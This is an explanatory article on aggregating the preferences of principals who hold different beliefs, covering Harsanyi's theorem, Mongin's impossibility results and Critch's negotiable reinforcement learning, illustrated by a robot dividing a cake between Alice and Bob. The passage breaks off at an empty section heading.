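# Pareto Aggregation for Principals Who Hold Different Beliefs

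## Beliefs, values and the Pareto principle

Pareto aggregation is the problem of combining several people's preferences into those of one decision-maker, who must follow any preference they all share. The modern theory dates from the 1950s, when economists wanted a foundation for judgements about social welfare. It applies equally to a trustee, a company board or a machine with several owners. The *principals* are the people, firms or states involved, and the *agent* decides on their behalf. (Economists usually write "individuals" and "the social observer".) The classic results assume that the principals agree about how likely things are. Real principals often disagree, and a very small example shows that this matters.

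In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) describe two people, Alice and Bob, whose robot is about to divide a cake between them. The robot can give all of it to Alice, all of it to Bob, or half to each. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither has seen the cake yet. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that it is red and a 10% chance that it is green, and Bob's probabilities are reversed. Neither cares about the colour. They know each other's probabilities and have already taken the disagreement into account, so neither wishes to revise.

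If the robot splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose they instead tell it to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and Bob, using his own probabilities, also expects 27. Both prefer this plan, even though neither cares about the colour itself. The plan is a bet on the colour, with the cake as the stake. Critch and Russell compare it to a $100 wager on the year of Michael Jackson's birth. The answer affects nothing else that either party will do, but it determines who receives the money from the person holding the stakes.

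The bet is still somewhat odd, because both people know that one of them will go without cake whatever the colour turns out to be.

### Acts, states and expected utility

The standard framework for describing such choices comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. Mongin and Pivato (2018) define its terms in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*. A *state* is one way the world might be, as far as the decision-maker can tell. Here there are two states, red and green. A *consequence* is a final outcome, such as half a cake each. An *act* assigns a consequence to every state. The table lists four of the robot's possible acts and gives Alice's utility, then Bob's, in each state.

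| Act | If red | If green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the cake | 20, 20 | 20, 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All to Alice | 30, 0 | 30, 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Alice if red, Bob if green | 30, 0 | 0, 30 | 27 | 27 |
| Bob if red, Alice if green | 0, 30 | 30, 0 | 3 | 3 |

The last two columns follow the rule of *subjective expected utility*. To value an act, a person multiplies the utility of its consequence in each state by their own probability for that state, and adds up the products:

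value of act *f* = p(s₁) × u(f(s₁)) + … + p(sₖ) × u(f(sₖ))

Here p is the person's probability distribution over the states, which represents their beliefs, and u is their utility function over consequences, which represents their values. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences among acts satisfy seven axioms ranks acts as if they were using this formula, and that p is unique.

The utilities are less fully determined. They represent how a person trades off chances, and *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) shows how to derive them from choices among gambles. If Alice's utilities are 0 for no cake, 20 for half a cake and 30 for a whole one, she is indifferent between half a cake for certain and a two-thirds chance of a whole one. Doubling all three numbers or adding 7 to each would not change any of her choices.

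Savage also assumes *state independence*, which will be important later. Half a cake must be worth the same to Alice whether the state is red or green. This assumption is not always plausible. Mongin and Pivato describe an observer who ranks one distribution of income above another in ordinary conditions, but might be indifferent between them if climate change had destroyed nearly all life on earth. Without state independence, however, choices don't reveal a unique set of probabilities. Someone who stakes cake on red may think red is likely, or may just like cake more when the state is red.

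### Unanimity before and after the fact

The Pareto principle ties the agent's preferences to those of the principals. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. Under the weak form, if every principal strictly prefers one option to another, the agent must too. The strong form has two parts. Under *Pareto indifference*, the agent is indifferent between two options if every principal is. Under *strict Pareto*, the agent prefers one option to another if at least one principal does and no principal has the opposite preference.

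Pareto principles also differ in what the principals must be unanimous about. The *ex ante* principle applies to acts, which each principal judges by their own probabilities before anyone knows the state. The *ex post* principle applies only to final outcomes.

The ex ante and ex post principles have different implications for the cake. Ex ante, Alice and Bob both prefer the colour bet to an even split, so the robot must prefer it too, even under the weak form. Ex post, they disagree whatever the colour. If the cake is red, Alice would rather have all of it than half, and Bob would rather have half than none; if it is green, their preferences are reversed. An agent bound only by the ex post principle may therefore split the cake. The ex ante principle is stronger and implies the ex post principle, because a certain outcome is an act with the same consequence in every state.

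Critch and Russell use a closely related notion, Pareto-optimality, which applies to policies. A *policy* is a plan that fixes what the agent will do after anything it might observe. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy is better for at least one principal and worse for none, where each principal judges by their own expectations. An agent that obeys strict Pareto and picks its favourite policy always picks a Pareto-optimal one, since otherwise strict Pareto would require it to prefer another policy.

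Under the Pareto principle, an option is socially better if everyone prefers it. Mongin points out that much of the principle's appeal comes from a different one, that an option is socially better if it is better for everyone. The two differ because people can prefer something that is not better for them. A smoker may prefer to go on smoking although stopping would be better for him on the whole. Alice and Bob both prefer to take the colour bet, without any weakness of will, although it cannot turn out better for both.

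### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi worked out how far unanimity takes an agent when nobody disputes the probabilities. His objects of choice were *lotteries*, lists of outcomes with a probability already attached to each, so that everyone who considers a lottery works from the same figures. He assumed that each principal ranks lotteries by expected utility, that the agent does too, and that the agent respects the principals' unanimous preferences. It follows that the agent's utility is a weighted sum of theirs:

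W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

The *weights* a₁ to aₙ are the same for every lottery, and the constant b doesn't affect any choice. The signs of the weights depend on which Pareto condition the agent satisfies, and Pivato lists the cases in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. Pareto indifference alone gives the weighted sum, but some weights might be zero or negative. If the agent also ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever every principal does, no weight is negative. With strict Pareto, every weight is positive. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi's proof used Pareto indifference and that he suggested the stronger version in a footnote.

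The result can be shown on a graph that plots each lottery as a point, with Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical. Giving Alice the cake is the point (30, 0), splitting it is (20, 20), and giving it to Bob is (0, 30). A lottery between two outcomes lies on the straight line joining them, at a position set by the probabilities, so the lotteries over all three outcomes fill a triangle. If two lotteries lie at the same point, both principals are indifferent between them, so by Pareto indifference the agent must be too. The agent's valuation therefore depends only on the position of the point. The agent also follows expected utility, so its value for a mixture of two lotteries is the average of its values for each, weighted by their probabilities. If the agent's value is plotted as height above the triangle, it therefore forms a plane. The height is a constant,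 plus a fixed number times Alice's expected utility, plus a fixed number times Bob's. Those two numbers are the weights, and under strict Pareto both are positive.

*Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) gives an algebraic proof for any number of principals. Suppose the agent's utility had a component that no combination of the principals' utilities could account for. Then a small shift in the probabilities of the outcomes, in the direction of that component, would leave every principal indifferent but not the agent, which violates Pareto indifference.

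The theorem also rules out a robot that adds a bonus for equality to the sum of its principals' utilities. Suppose there is a fourth option, throwing the cake away, which gives both principals 0, and the robot awards itself 5 extra points whenever Alice and Bob end up equal. Tossing a fair coin for the whole cake gives each of them 15 in expectation, as does a gamble that splits the cake with probability 0.75 and throws it away otherwise. The robot scores the coin toss at 30 and the gamble at 35. If the chance of a split falls to 0.74, each principal expects only 14.8 from the gamble, so both prefer the coin toss. The robot still chooses the gamble, which it scores at 34.6. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* (coherent extrapolated volition, one proposal for what an AI acting for all of humanity should pursue), argues that such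 an AI may likewise make a choice that everyone rejects if it has an extra term for equality.

Egalitarians can reply by giving up a different premise. An expected-utility agent with equal weights is indifferent between tossing a coin for the cake and giving it to Alice. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued that the coin toss is better because it gives the other person a fair chance. As Mongin and Pivato recount, he concluded that the social observer should not be required to maximize expected utility. This dispute would exist even if everyone had the same beliefs.

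### What the weights leave open

Harsanyi's theorem gives the form of the agent's objective but hardly constrains the weights. If Alice's utility has weight r and Bob's has weight 1 − r, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20 for any r. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, shows that the robot splits the cake when r is between one third and two thirds, and otherwise gives it all to one person. All of these policies are consistent with the theorem. Even a policy of serving Alice and ignoring Bob can be Pareto-optimal, though Critch remarks that two nations bargaining over a shared machine would be very unlikely to agree to it.

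The weights mean little until someone fixes the units of utility, since doubling Alice's utilities and halving her weight leaves the robot's behavior unchanged. Even with the units fixed, the weights may not be unique. If two principals have identical utilities, for example, only their combined weight affects what the robot does. Pivato gives the condition that makes the weights unique, which is that for each principal there must be a pair of lotteries between which that principal has a preference and all the others are indifferent.

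The units raise the old question of whether one person's utility can be compared with another's. The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's utilities do not measure well-being. Alice's figures of 0, 20 and 30, for example, represent how she ranks gambles over cake. She might rank them that way out of caution, so the figures do not establish that the first half of the cake pleases her twice as much as the second. Mongin and Pivato take a middle position. They argue that the objection exposes a logical gap, but that further axioms could fill it and Sen's followers are wrong to conclude that nothing could.

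The objection matters less to someone designing an agent for particular principals than to a moral philosopher, because the principals can negotiate the weights without agreeing on what, if anything, the weighted total measures.

### The assumption of shared probabilities

Harsanyi's lotteries used objective probabilities, as Baccelli and Pivato (2020) point out in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*. This is the bigger limitation, because it left his principals with nothing factual to disagree about. Mongin and Pivato contrast roulette, where everyone uses the same odds, with a horse race, where bettors estimate their own odds and usually bet because those estimates differ.

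Suppose Alice and Bob shared a probability p that the cake is red. The colour bet would give Alice 30p and Bob 30(1 − p). For both to prefer it to an even split, p would have to be both above two thirds and below one third, which is impossible, so an agent that always split the cake would not violate the Pareto principle. With their actual beliefs, the bet gives each of them 27. The point (27, 27) is well outside the triangle of points that common probabilities allow, and Harsanyi's conclusion no longer follows from his premises.

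Four requirements now apply to the agent, each modest on its own. It should have one probability distribution over the states and one state-independent utility function over consequences. It should respect every unanimous ex ante preference among acts. And it should give each principal's utility some positive weight in its decisions.

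## Why no agent can satisfy every requirement when beliefs differ

These requirements conflict when principals who hold different beliefs also have sufficiently different values. The proof takes a few lines of algebra and uses Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann's framework, which Mongin adopts in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*. In this framework, people may disagree about the probabilities of the states, but consequences can include lotteries with agreed odds, such as the toss of a fair coin.

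### From unanimity to equal beliefs

The principals are numbered 1 to n. Principal i has probabilities pᵢ and a utility function uᵢ, and Uᵢ(f) is that principal's expected utility for an act f under pᵢ. The agent's probabilities, utility function and expected utility are p₀, u₀ and U₀.

The proof starts with Harsanyi's reasoning, applied to acts instead of lotteries. Plot each act as a point whose coordinates are the principals' expected utilities, each calculated with that principal's own probabilities. Tossing a fair coin to choose between two acts gives a point halfway between them, so the agent's valuation again forms a plane, and for every act f

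U₀(f) = a₁U₁(f) + … + aₙUₙ(f) + b

Different beliefs don't affect the argument so far, because they only change where the acts lie on the plot. Under strict Pareto every weight is positive, as in Harsanyi's theorem. But the left-hand side must itself be an expected utility, computed from one probability distribution and one utility function. A sum of expected utilities that use different probabilities usually does not have that form.

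To see when it does, we can set everyone's utility for some outcome z to zero, which changes nobody's choices. An act that gives z in every state is then worth zero to everyone, so b must be zero.

Now take an act that gives some outcome x in every state. Its expected utility is simply the utility of x, whatever the probabilities, so

u₀(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x)

Next take an act that gives x in one state, s, and z in all the others. It is worth pᵢ(s)uᵢ(x) to principal i, because z contributes nothing. Therefore

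p₀(s)u₀(x) = a₁p₁(s)u₁(x) + … + aₙpₙ(s)uₙ(x)

Multiplying the equation for the constant act by p₀(s) makes its left-hand side p₀(s)u₀(x) as well. Subtracting it from the equation for the single-state act leaves

a₁(p₁(s) − p₀(s))u₁(x) + … + aₙ(pₙ(s) − p₀(s))uₙ(x) = 0

The equation must hold for every outcome x, and for a given state s the coefficients on the utilities are the same for every x. If a principal's coefficient were not zero, the equation would express that principal's utility function as a combination of the others'. Suppose that no principal's utility function is such a combination. Then every coefficient is zero, so each principal either has zero weight or gives state s exactly the probability that the agent gives it. This is true for every state, so every principal with non-zero weight must hold exactly the agent's beliefs, and two principals who disagree cannot both have non-zero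 weight.

The same conflict arises no matter how the agent gets its probabilities, whether it averages the principals' beliefs, does its own research or even knows the true probabilities.

### The proof applied to the cake

For Alice and Bob, let the reference outcome be throwing the cake away, which gives both of them 0. Let a be Alice's weight, b Bob's weight and p₀ the robot's probability that the cake is red. Giving Alice the cake is worth 30 to her and 0 to Bob, so if x is that outcome and s is the red state, the final equation becomes

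30a(0.9 − p₀) = 0

If x is giving the cake to Bob, it becomes

30b(0.1 − p₀) = 0

If both weights are positive, the robot must think that red has a 90% chance and also that it has a 10% chance.

The same conclusion follows without any weights. Suppose the robot compares two plans. Under the first, Alice gets the cake if it is red. Under the second, she gets it with a 90% chance, decided by a random draw whose odds everyone accepts. Under either plan, the robot throws the cake away if Alice doesn't get it. Alice expects 27 from either plan and Bob expects 0, so both are indifferent and the robot must be too. If the robot cares at all whether Alice gets cake, it must therefore give red a probability of 90%. If Bob takes Alice's place and the odds of the draw drop to 10%, Bob expects 3 from either plan and Alice expects 0, so a robot that cares whether Bob gets cake must give red a probability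 of 10%.

In each comparison, only one of Alice and Bob has anything at stake, and the robot uses that person's view of the odds. The conflict therefore does not require a bet between them, or anything as unusual as the colour bet. It arises whenever one agent with one set of beliefs defers to each principal's beliefs in that principal's own affairs.

### How different the values must be

The proof assumed that no principal's utility is a combination of the others'. Mongin shows that this is equivalent to Pivato's condition for unique weights, which is that each principal cares about some choice that leaves everyone else indifferent. The cake example satisfies this condition, because Bob does not mind whether Alice gets the cake or the robot throws it away, and Alice feels the same about Bob's cake. The condition is plausible whenever the agent divides private goods among people who care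 mainly about their own share.

The assumption that the principals' utilities are independent is less plausible for a single joint decision with few possible outcomes. Independence among n principals requires at least n + 1 outcomes, so the utilities of nine directors choosing among four sites for a factory cannot be independent. An agent can sometimes use the resulting relation between their utilities to satisfy every requirement.

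Suppose Bob comes to share Alice's belief that red has a 90% chance, and a third principal, Carol, thinks the chance is 10%. Carol wants no cake herself, but she wants to maximize the sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities. An agent that weights all three equally and gives red a probability of 50%, which matches nobody's belief, respects every unanimous preference. In the final equation, Alice's and Bob's terms add up to 0.4 times the sum of their utilities, and Carol's term is −0.4 times the same sum, so the terms cancel.

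This kind of escape does not always produce a compromise. Suppose the robot can neither cut the cake nor throw it away, so that any gain for Alice is an equal loss for Bob. An agent that gives Alice ten times Bob's weight can then satisfy strict Pareto only if it assigns red a probability of about 98.9%, which is further from Bob's belief than Alice's own belief is.

With only two principals, a slight difference in utility functions is enough to cause the conflict. Mongin shows that it arises for any two people with different beliefs unless their utility functions are identical or exactly opposed after adjusting the units. For example, if two parents with different beliefs both care mostly about how much cake their daughter gets, but one also cares slightly about getting cake herself, the proof applies.

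If the parents have exactly the same values, however, the conflict disappears. When every principal has the same utility function u, the final equation reduces to

a₁(p₁(s) − p₀(s)) + … + aₙ(pₙ(s) − p₀(s)) = 0

and its solution is to make p₀ the weighted average of the principals' probabilities. If Alice and Bob both cared only about their daughter's share and had equal weights, the robot would give red a probability of 50%, and it would respect every preference that they had in common. An agent can thus combine different values if beliefs are shared, as Harsanyi showed, and different beliefs if values are shared. Principals who differ in both respects are the difficult case, and probably the usual one.

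### Why a very small difference of belief is enough

The final equation contains the difference between each principal's probability and the agent's, and even a small difference violates it. If Alice thinks red has a 51% chance and Bob thinks it has a 49% chance, the robot's probability must equal both 0.51 and 0.49, which is as impossible as equalling both 0.9 and 0.1.

Suppose the robot gives red a probability of 50%, weights Alice and Bob equally, and has to choose between two ways of allocating the whole cake. One is a fair coin toss, which gives each of them 15 in expectation. The other is the colour bet, with an added 1% chance that the robot throws the cake away. Alice and Bob each expect 0.99 × 0.51 × 30 ≈ 15.15 from the bet, so both prefer it. The robot's score depends only on the chance that someone gets the cake, so it scores the coin toss at 30 and the bet at 0.99 × 30 = 29.7,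 and chooses the coin toss.

The contradiction is as strong as before, but Alice and Bob now each lose only about 0.15 units of utility, whereas with their original beliefs they would each have lost nearly 12 in the same comparison. The loss also depends on which acts are available. If the robot could split the cake, both would prefer that to either gamble, and the robot would agree with them. The theorem requires the agent to respect unanimity over every act that anyone could describe, including many that it will never face. A designer whose principals hold nearly the same beliefs might reasonably accept a few small violations.

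In Savage's framework, almost any disagreement can be turned into one about whether an event is more likely than not. Mongin shows that any difference between two people's probabilities is enough. Suppose Alice gives red a 31% chance and Bob gives it 30%, so both consider it unlikely. A broader event happens if the cake is red, or if it is green and an unrelated draw succeeds, which both give a 28% chance. Alice gives this event a probability of 0.31 + 0.28 × 0.69 ≈ 0.503, and Bob gives it 0.30 + 0.28 × 0.70 = 0.496. Alice can bet on this event and Bob against it, each taking the side they think more likely. Savage's axioms guarantee that such events exist, because they allow anyone to divide an event into parts of any relative size.

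This sensitivity can remain even when beliefs are vaguer. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, considers principals who each entertain many probability distributions and find some more plausible than others. The planner still has to ignore someone unless at least one distribution is among those every principal considers most plausible.

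### How the theorems developed

The problem predates the general proof. In 1968 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa described a panel of experts whose opinions a neutral decision-maker has to combine. Metschl's *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty* adapts Raiffa's example to two people who must choose between options x and y, with two possible states, s₁ and s₂. The last row of the table shows the averages of their probabilities and utilities, and the expected utilities calculated from those averages.

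| | Probability of s₁ | x in s₁ | x in s₂ | y in s₁ | y in s₂ | Expected from x | Expected from y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.2 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Second person | 0.7 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Averages | 0.45 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6.0 | 4.45 |

Both people prefer y, but a decision-maker who uses the averages prefers x.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs* that no formula within a broad class is usefully better than averaging. They assume *separate aggregation*, which means that the group forms its probabilities only from the members' probabilities and its utilities only from the members' utilities. They also assume that the group must adopt any belief all its members share, and that its decisions must always be Pareto-optimal. Under these assumptions, the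 only way to form the group's beliefs is to copy those of one member.

Sprumont (2018) notes in *Belief-weighted Nash Aggregation of Savage Preferences* that Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem belongs to a *multi-profile* setting, where the group needs a general rule that it can apply to many possible combinations of beliefs and values. The algebraic proof takes a single set of principals, with their actual beliefs and values, and shows that when utilities are independent, no probability distribution meets the requirements, however the agent chooses it. The group therefore can't avoid the impossibility by abandoning separate aggregation and letting its probabilities also depend on what its members want.

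In 1989 Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish proved a single-profile result of this kind for two Bayesians, meaning people who maximize expected utility by their own probabilities. Their setting allowed lotteries with agreed odds. If the two people differ in their beliefs, and their utilities are neither equivalent nor exactly opposed, a Bayesian ranking can follow all their shared strict preferences only if it is identical to one person's ranking. Under the same conditions, no Bayesian ranking satisfies strict Pareto. Mongin derives a closely related result as a special case of his own theorem.

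*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) extended the analysis to any number of people in Savage's framework. That framework has no coins with agreed odds, so Mongin used the axiom that lets people divide events into ever smaller parts to show that the agent's valuation forms a plane. Once he had the weighted sum, the remaining algebra was much the same. His conclusions depend on which version of the Pareto principle the agent obeys and on how the principals differ, including whether their functions are independent, meaning that no principal's function is a combination of the others'.

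| How the principals differ | Under Pareto indifference or weak Pareto | Under strong Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Independent utilities | The agent has one principal's probabilities | Impossible unless all principals have the same probabilities |
| Independent probabilities | The agent has one principal's utilities | Impossible unless all principals have equivalent utilities |
| Both independent | The agent has one principal's whole ranking | Impossible |

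Pareto indifference alone also permits an agent that reverses one principal's utilities, since that agent is still indifferent whenever all the principals are. Weak Pareto constrains the agent only if there are two acts that all the principals rank in the same strict order. Mongin points out that independent utilities guarantee such a pair. For example, Alice and Bob both prefer splitting the cake evenly to throwing it away.

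Mongin uses the word *dictator* for a principal whose probabilities match the agent's. Such a probability dictator need not have any power over the agent, and there can be several at once. Suppose 99 principals share a belief and one disagrees. Under weak Pareto, an agent can adopt the majority's belief and give all 99 positive weight, but if utilities are independent, it must give the dissenter zero weight.

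Strong Pareto rules out even a robot that copies Alice in everything. Such a robot satisfies weak Pareto, because whenever both principals strictly prefer one act to another, Alice does, and so the robot does too. But Alice is indifferent between giving the cake to Bob and throwing it away, so the robot is also indifferent. Strict Pareto, which is part of strong Pareto, requires the robot to give the cake to Bob, since he gains and nobody loses.

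These results also matter for ordinary institutions. Mongin describes an insurer who wants expert advice on a new policy but does not know how to elicit the experts' probabilities. To use their knowledge anyway, the insurer can ask which version of the policy they prefer and follow their unanimous answers. But if the experts differ in both beliefs and values, the insurer cannot hold coherent beliefs and values that always support those answers, unless it simply copies one expert. Baccelli and Pivato add that the theorem casts doubt on a standard practice in economics, judging financial markets by whether they satisfy people's ex ante preferences.

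### Which of Savage's axioms cause the conflict

An agent might not need all of Savage's axioms. Chambers and Hayashi (2006), in *Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*, traced the conflict to two of them, P3 and P4. Roughly, P3 requires the agent to rank outcomes the same way whatever event occurs, which keeps its values stable. P4 requires that the agent's choice of which event to stake a prize on not depend on the prize, so that we can infer from its bets which events it thinks more likely.

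Both fail for a robot that adds up Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, calculating each with that person's own probabilities. This robot satisfies strong Pareto by construction. If it had to give the cake to the same person whatever the colour, it would be indifferent between Alice and Bob, because either choice scores 30. If it can make the recipient depend on the colour, giving Alice a red cake contributes 0.9 × 30 = 27 to the total, while giving Bob a red cake contributes only 3. For a green cake, the figures are reversed. The robot therefore violates P3, because it prefers Alice to have a red cake and Bob to have a green one although neither of them cares about colour.

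The robot also violates P4. If the prize is a cake for Alice, it prefers betting on red (which scores 27) to betting on green (which scores 3). If the prize is a cake for Bob, it prefers betting on green. An observer inferring the robot's beliefs from these choices would conclude that it thinks red is more likely when the prize is for Alice and green is more likely when the prize is for Bob.

Chambers and Hayashi found that each axiom on its own is incompatible with strong Pareto. This is stronger than the claim that Savage's axioms are too demanding as a set. An agent cannot avoid the conflict by keeping its values stable and letting its implied beliefs vary with the prize, or by keeping its beliefs stable and letting its values vary. Sprumont adds that the conflict arises for some sets of principals but not all, which fits the case of the parents with identical values. Chambers and Hayashi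 also found that, without these axioms, if the agent's utility may vary with the state, Pareto indifference still requires the agent to value acts by a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, as the adding robot does.

### What each response gives up

An agent could avoid the contradiction by giving some principals no weight, but then it would hardly be acting for all of them. The main responses instead give everyone positive weight and weaken another requirement. Mongin judged in 1997 that most writers preferred to keep Savage's axioms for the agent and abandon the ex ante Pareto principle, usually because they considered the axioms requirements of rationality. He replied that this needs an argument, since it is not obvious that an observer who combines other people's preferences must obey the same axioms as they do.

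The responses differ as follows:

- An agent can respect every unanimous ex ante preference if it gives up the combination of one set of beliefs and one state-independent utility function. Its priorities among the principals then vary with the state, as the adding robot's do.
- An agent can keep one probability distribution and one utility function if it gives up the ex ante Pareto principle. Unanimity then binds it only about final outcomes.
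- An agent can keep one probability distribution and one utility function while giving up only part of the ex ante principle. In 2004 Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed that unanimity should bind the agent when the principals agree on the relevant probabilities. The agent's beliefs are then a weighted average of theirs, and its utility function is a weighted sum of theirs.
- An agent can give up having a single probability distribution and use a set of them. It may then be unable to rank some pairs of acts, and Nakamura's theorem limits how much disagreement this can accommodate.

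## Keeping unanimity: policies that shift weight toward the better predictor

The robot that adds up Alice's and Bob's expected utilities respects every unanimous preference, but it makes only one choice. Most agents act many times and learn as they go. In 2017 Critch proved that a Pareto-optimal policy for such an agent must start with a weight for each principal and multiply each weight by the probability that the principal assigned to what the agent then observes. The principal who predicts better therefore gains influence over later decisions.

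Critch and Russell restated the theorem later that year, and *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) added a small grid-world simulation. Economists had already derived a similar rule for people with different beliefs who share risks. In an efficient contract, the relative weight of any two people follows the relative probabilities they gave to what has happened. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Critch guessed that nobody had proved his version earlier because few people worked on both sequential decisions and disagreement.

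### Each principal's view of the problem

Critch models the agent's situation as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), the kind of problem a doctor faces when treating a disease she cannot see directly. At each step the environment is in a hidden state, and the agent receives an observation, such as a test result, whose probability depends on that state. The agent then takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The process ends after a fixed number of steps, and a utility function scores the whole sequence of states.

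Alice and Bob each have their own POMDP. The two POMDPs must have the same possible actions, possible observations and number of steps, so that any policy for one is also a policy for the other. Everything else can differ, including the starting probabilities, the effects of actions, the reliability of the sensors and even the list of hidden states. In Critch's original cake example, Alice and Bob agree about the cake but disagree about the robot's sensors. Alice thinks the sensors will probably show the cake with a red tint, and Bob thinks they will probably show it with a green one. The calculations are the same as when Alice and Bob disagree about the cake itself.

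The theorem assumes that the principals have *common knowledge* of the policy and of one another's beliefs, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. The cake example made the same assumption, which Critch and Russell call critical. If Alice suspected that Bob had already peeked at the cake, she would want to learn from him, and a policy that looked good by her present beliefs might look bad by her revised ones. The algebra works for any two compatible POMDPs, but its conclusion matters only to principals who will stand by the beliefs those POMDPs describe.

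### From Pareto-optimality to a coin toss

The robot has three options for a red cake and three for a green one, so it has nine policies if it does not randomise. Four of these, including always splitting the cake, are worse for both principals than the colour bet. The table shows the other five, and its last column gives the starting weights for Alice, out of a total of 1, at which each policy is best.

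| If red | If green | Alice expects | Bob expects | Alice's starting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 | above 0.95 |
| All to Alice | Split | 29 | 18 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 | 0.18 to 0.82 |
| Split | All to Bob | 18 | 29 | 0.05 to 0.18 |
| All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 | below 0.05 |

The robot can also mix policies. Before it observes anything, it picks a policy at random and follows that policy to the end. If it picks between the second and third rows with equal chances, Alice expects 28 and Bob expects 22.5, halfway between their values in those rows. By varying the chances, the robot can reach every point on the straight line between any two policies on a graph like the one for Harsanyi's theorem. This makes the set of achievable points *convex*, which means it has no dents or holes.

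A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the upper right edge of this set. Because the set is convex, we can draw a straight line through the policy's point that leaves the whole set on one side. The slope of the line gives two weights, w₁ for Alice and w₂ for Bob, neither of them negative, such that no policy has a higher total of

w₁ × Alice's expected utility + w₂ × Bob's expected utility

Each principal's expectation is the one they hold at the outset, based on their own probabilities. The converse also holds when both weights are positive. If a policy maximizes this total, no other policy can be better for one principal and worse for neither, because it would have a higher total. With weights of one half each, the five policies in the table score 15, 23.5, 27, 23.5 and 15, so the robot chooses the colour bet.

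A weight of zero complicates this slightly. Suppose the robot also has a biscuit that only Bob wants, and Bob's weight is zero. The total is the same whether the robot gives Bob the biscuit or throws it away, so a policy that throws it away can still maximize the total. But giving Bob the biscuit would make him better off without making Alice worse off. The wasteful policy is therefore Pareto-optimal only in the weak sense that no other policy is better for both principals. Critch's paper and the one by Desai and colleagues both use this weak definition, which makes the equivalence exact. Critch and Russell allow zero weights but use the strict definition, so the biscuit is a counterexample to their version. Their version holds if both weights must be positive.

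The next step of the proof treats the weights as probabilities. Only their ratio matters, so we can scale them to add up to 1. A coin then lands on Alice's side with probability w₁ and on Bob's side with probability w₂. The side it lands on determines whose beliefs describe the world and whose utility function gives the score. The agent never sees how it lands. Its expected score in this combined problem is w₁ times Alice's expected utility plus w₂ times Bob's, which is the total that a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes. A policy is therefore Pareto-optimal for Alice and Bob exactly when, for some choice of weights, it is the best policy for a single agent facing this combined problem.

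Two standard results about single agents now apply. Under Bellman's principle of optimality, an optimal policy makes the best choice after any history that could occur, regardless of what the agent would have done after other histories. Bayes' rule determines what the agent should believe about the coin. If the robot sees a red cake, the coin probably landed on Alice's side, because red was more likely in her world. The robot's own actions give it no evidence about the coin, since it chooses them the same way whichever side came up.

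### The recursion

Let h be the history so far, meaning everything the agent has observed and done. Let p₁(h) be the probability that Alice gave at the outset to the observations in h, supposing that the agent took the actions in h. Let E₁(d | h) be the utility that Alice's beliefs, updated on h, lead her to expect if the agent now takes action d and then follows the rest of its policy. Define p₂ and E₂ in the same way for Bob. A policy is Pareto-optimal, in the weak sense, if and only if there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ such that after every history the agent chooses d to maximize

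w₁ × p₁(h) × E₁(d | h) + w₂ × p₂(h) × E₂(d | h)

This is a recursion because the value of an action depends on what the agent will do afterwards. One finds the policy by solving the last step and then working backwards to the first. Each additional principal adds a term.

The formula uses each principal's beliefs in two ways. The agent uses Alice's beliefs to judge how well an action serves her, and it uses the accuracy of her past predictions to decide how much weight to give her. Critch illustrates the second use with the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. Alice is 90% sure that they will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. If the principals start with equal weights and the Horsemen appear, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's becomes 0.9 to 0.2, which gives Alice 82% of the total. If the Horsemen don't appear, the ratio becomes 0.1 to 0.8, and Alice has 11%.

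When the principals share the same beliefs, p₁(h) and p₂(h) are always equal and cancel out, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights as a special case.

The starting weights w₁ and w₂ never change, even when beliefs differ. It may seem strange that an agent which maximizes a fixed weighted sum should end up with shifting priorities, but the algebra is short. With equal starting weights, the robot's total at the outset is

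½ × (0.9 × Alice's utility if red + 0.1 × Alice's utility if green) + ½ × (0.1 × Bob's utility if red + 0.9 × Bob's utility if green)

The robot's treatment of a red cake affects only the two terms for red, which are

½ × (0.9 × Alice's utility if red + 0.1 × Bob's utility if red)

To maximize the original total, the robot must therefore count Alice's utility nine times as heavily as Bob's whenever the cake is red. If it went back to equal weights after seeing the colour, it would no longer be maximizing that total.

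Critch also considers a more literal reading of the imaginary coin, in which the agent acts as if there were a fact about whose values are correct, and as if evidence about the physical world were evidence about that fact. Philosophers usually regard this as confusing "is" with "ought", and Critch agrees that the interpretation is unnatural. But he suggests that a person whose priorities changed this way might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

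### Why a weight fixed after observation fails

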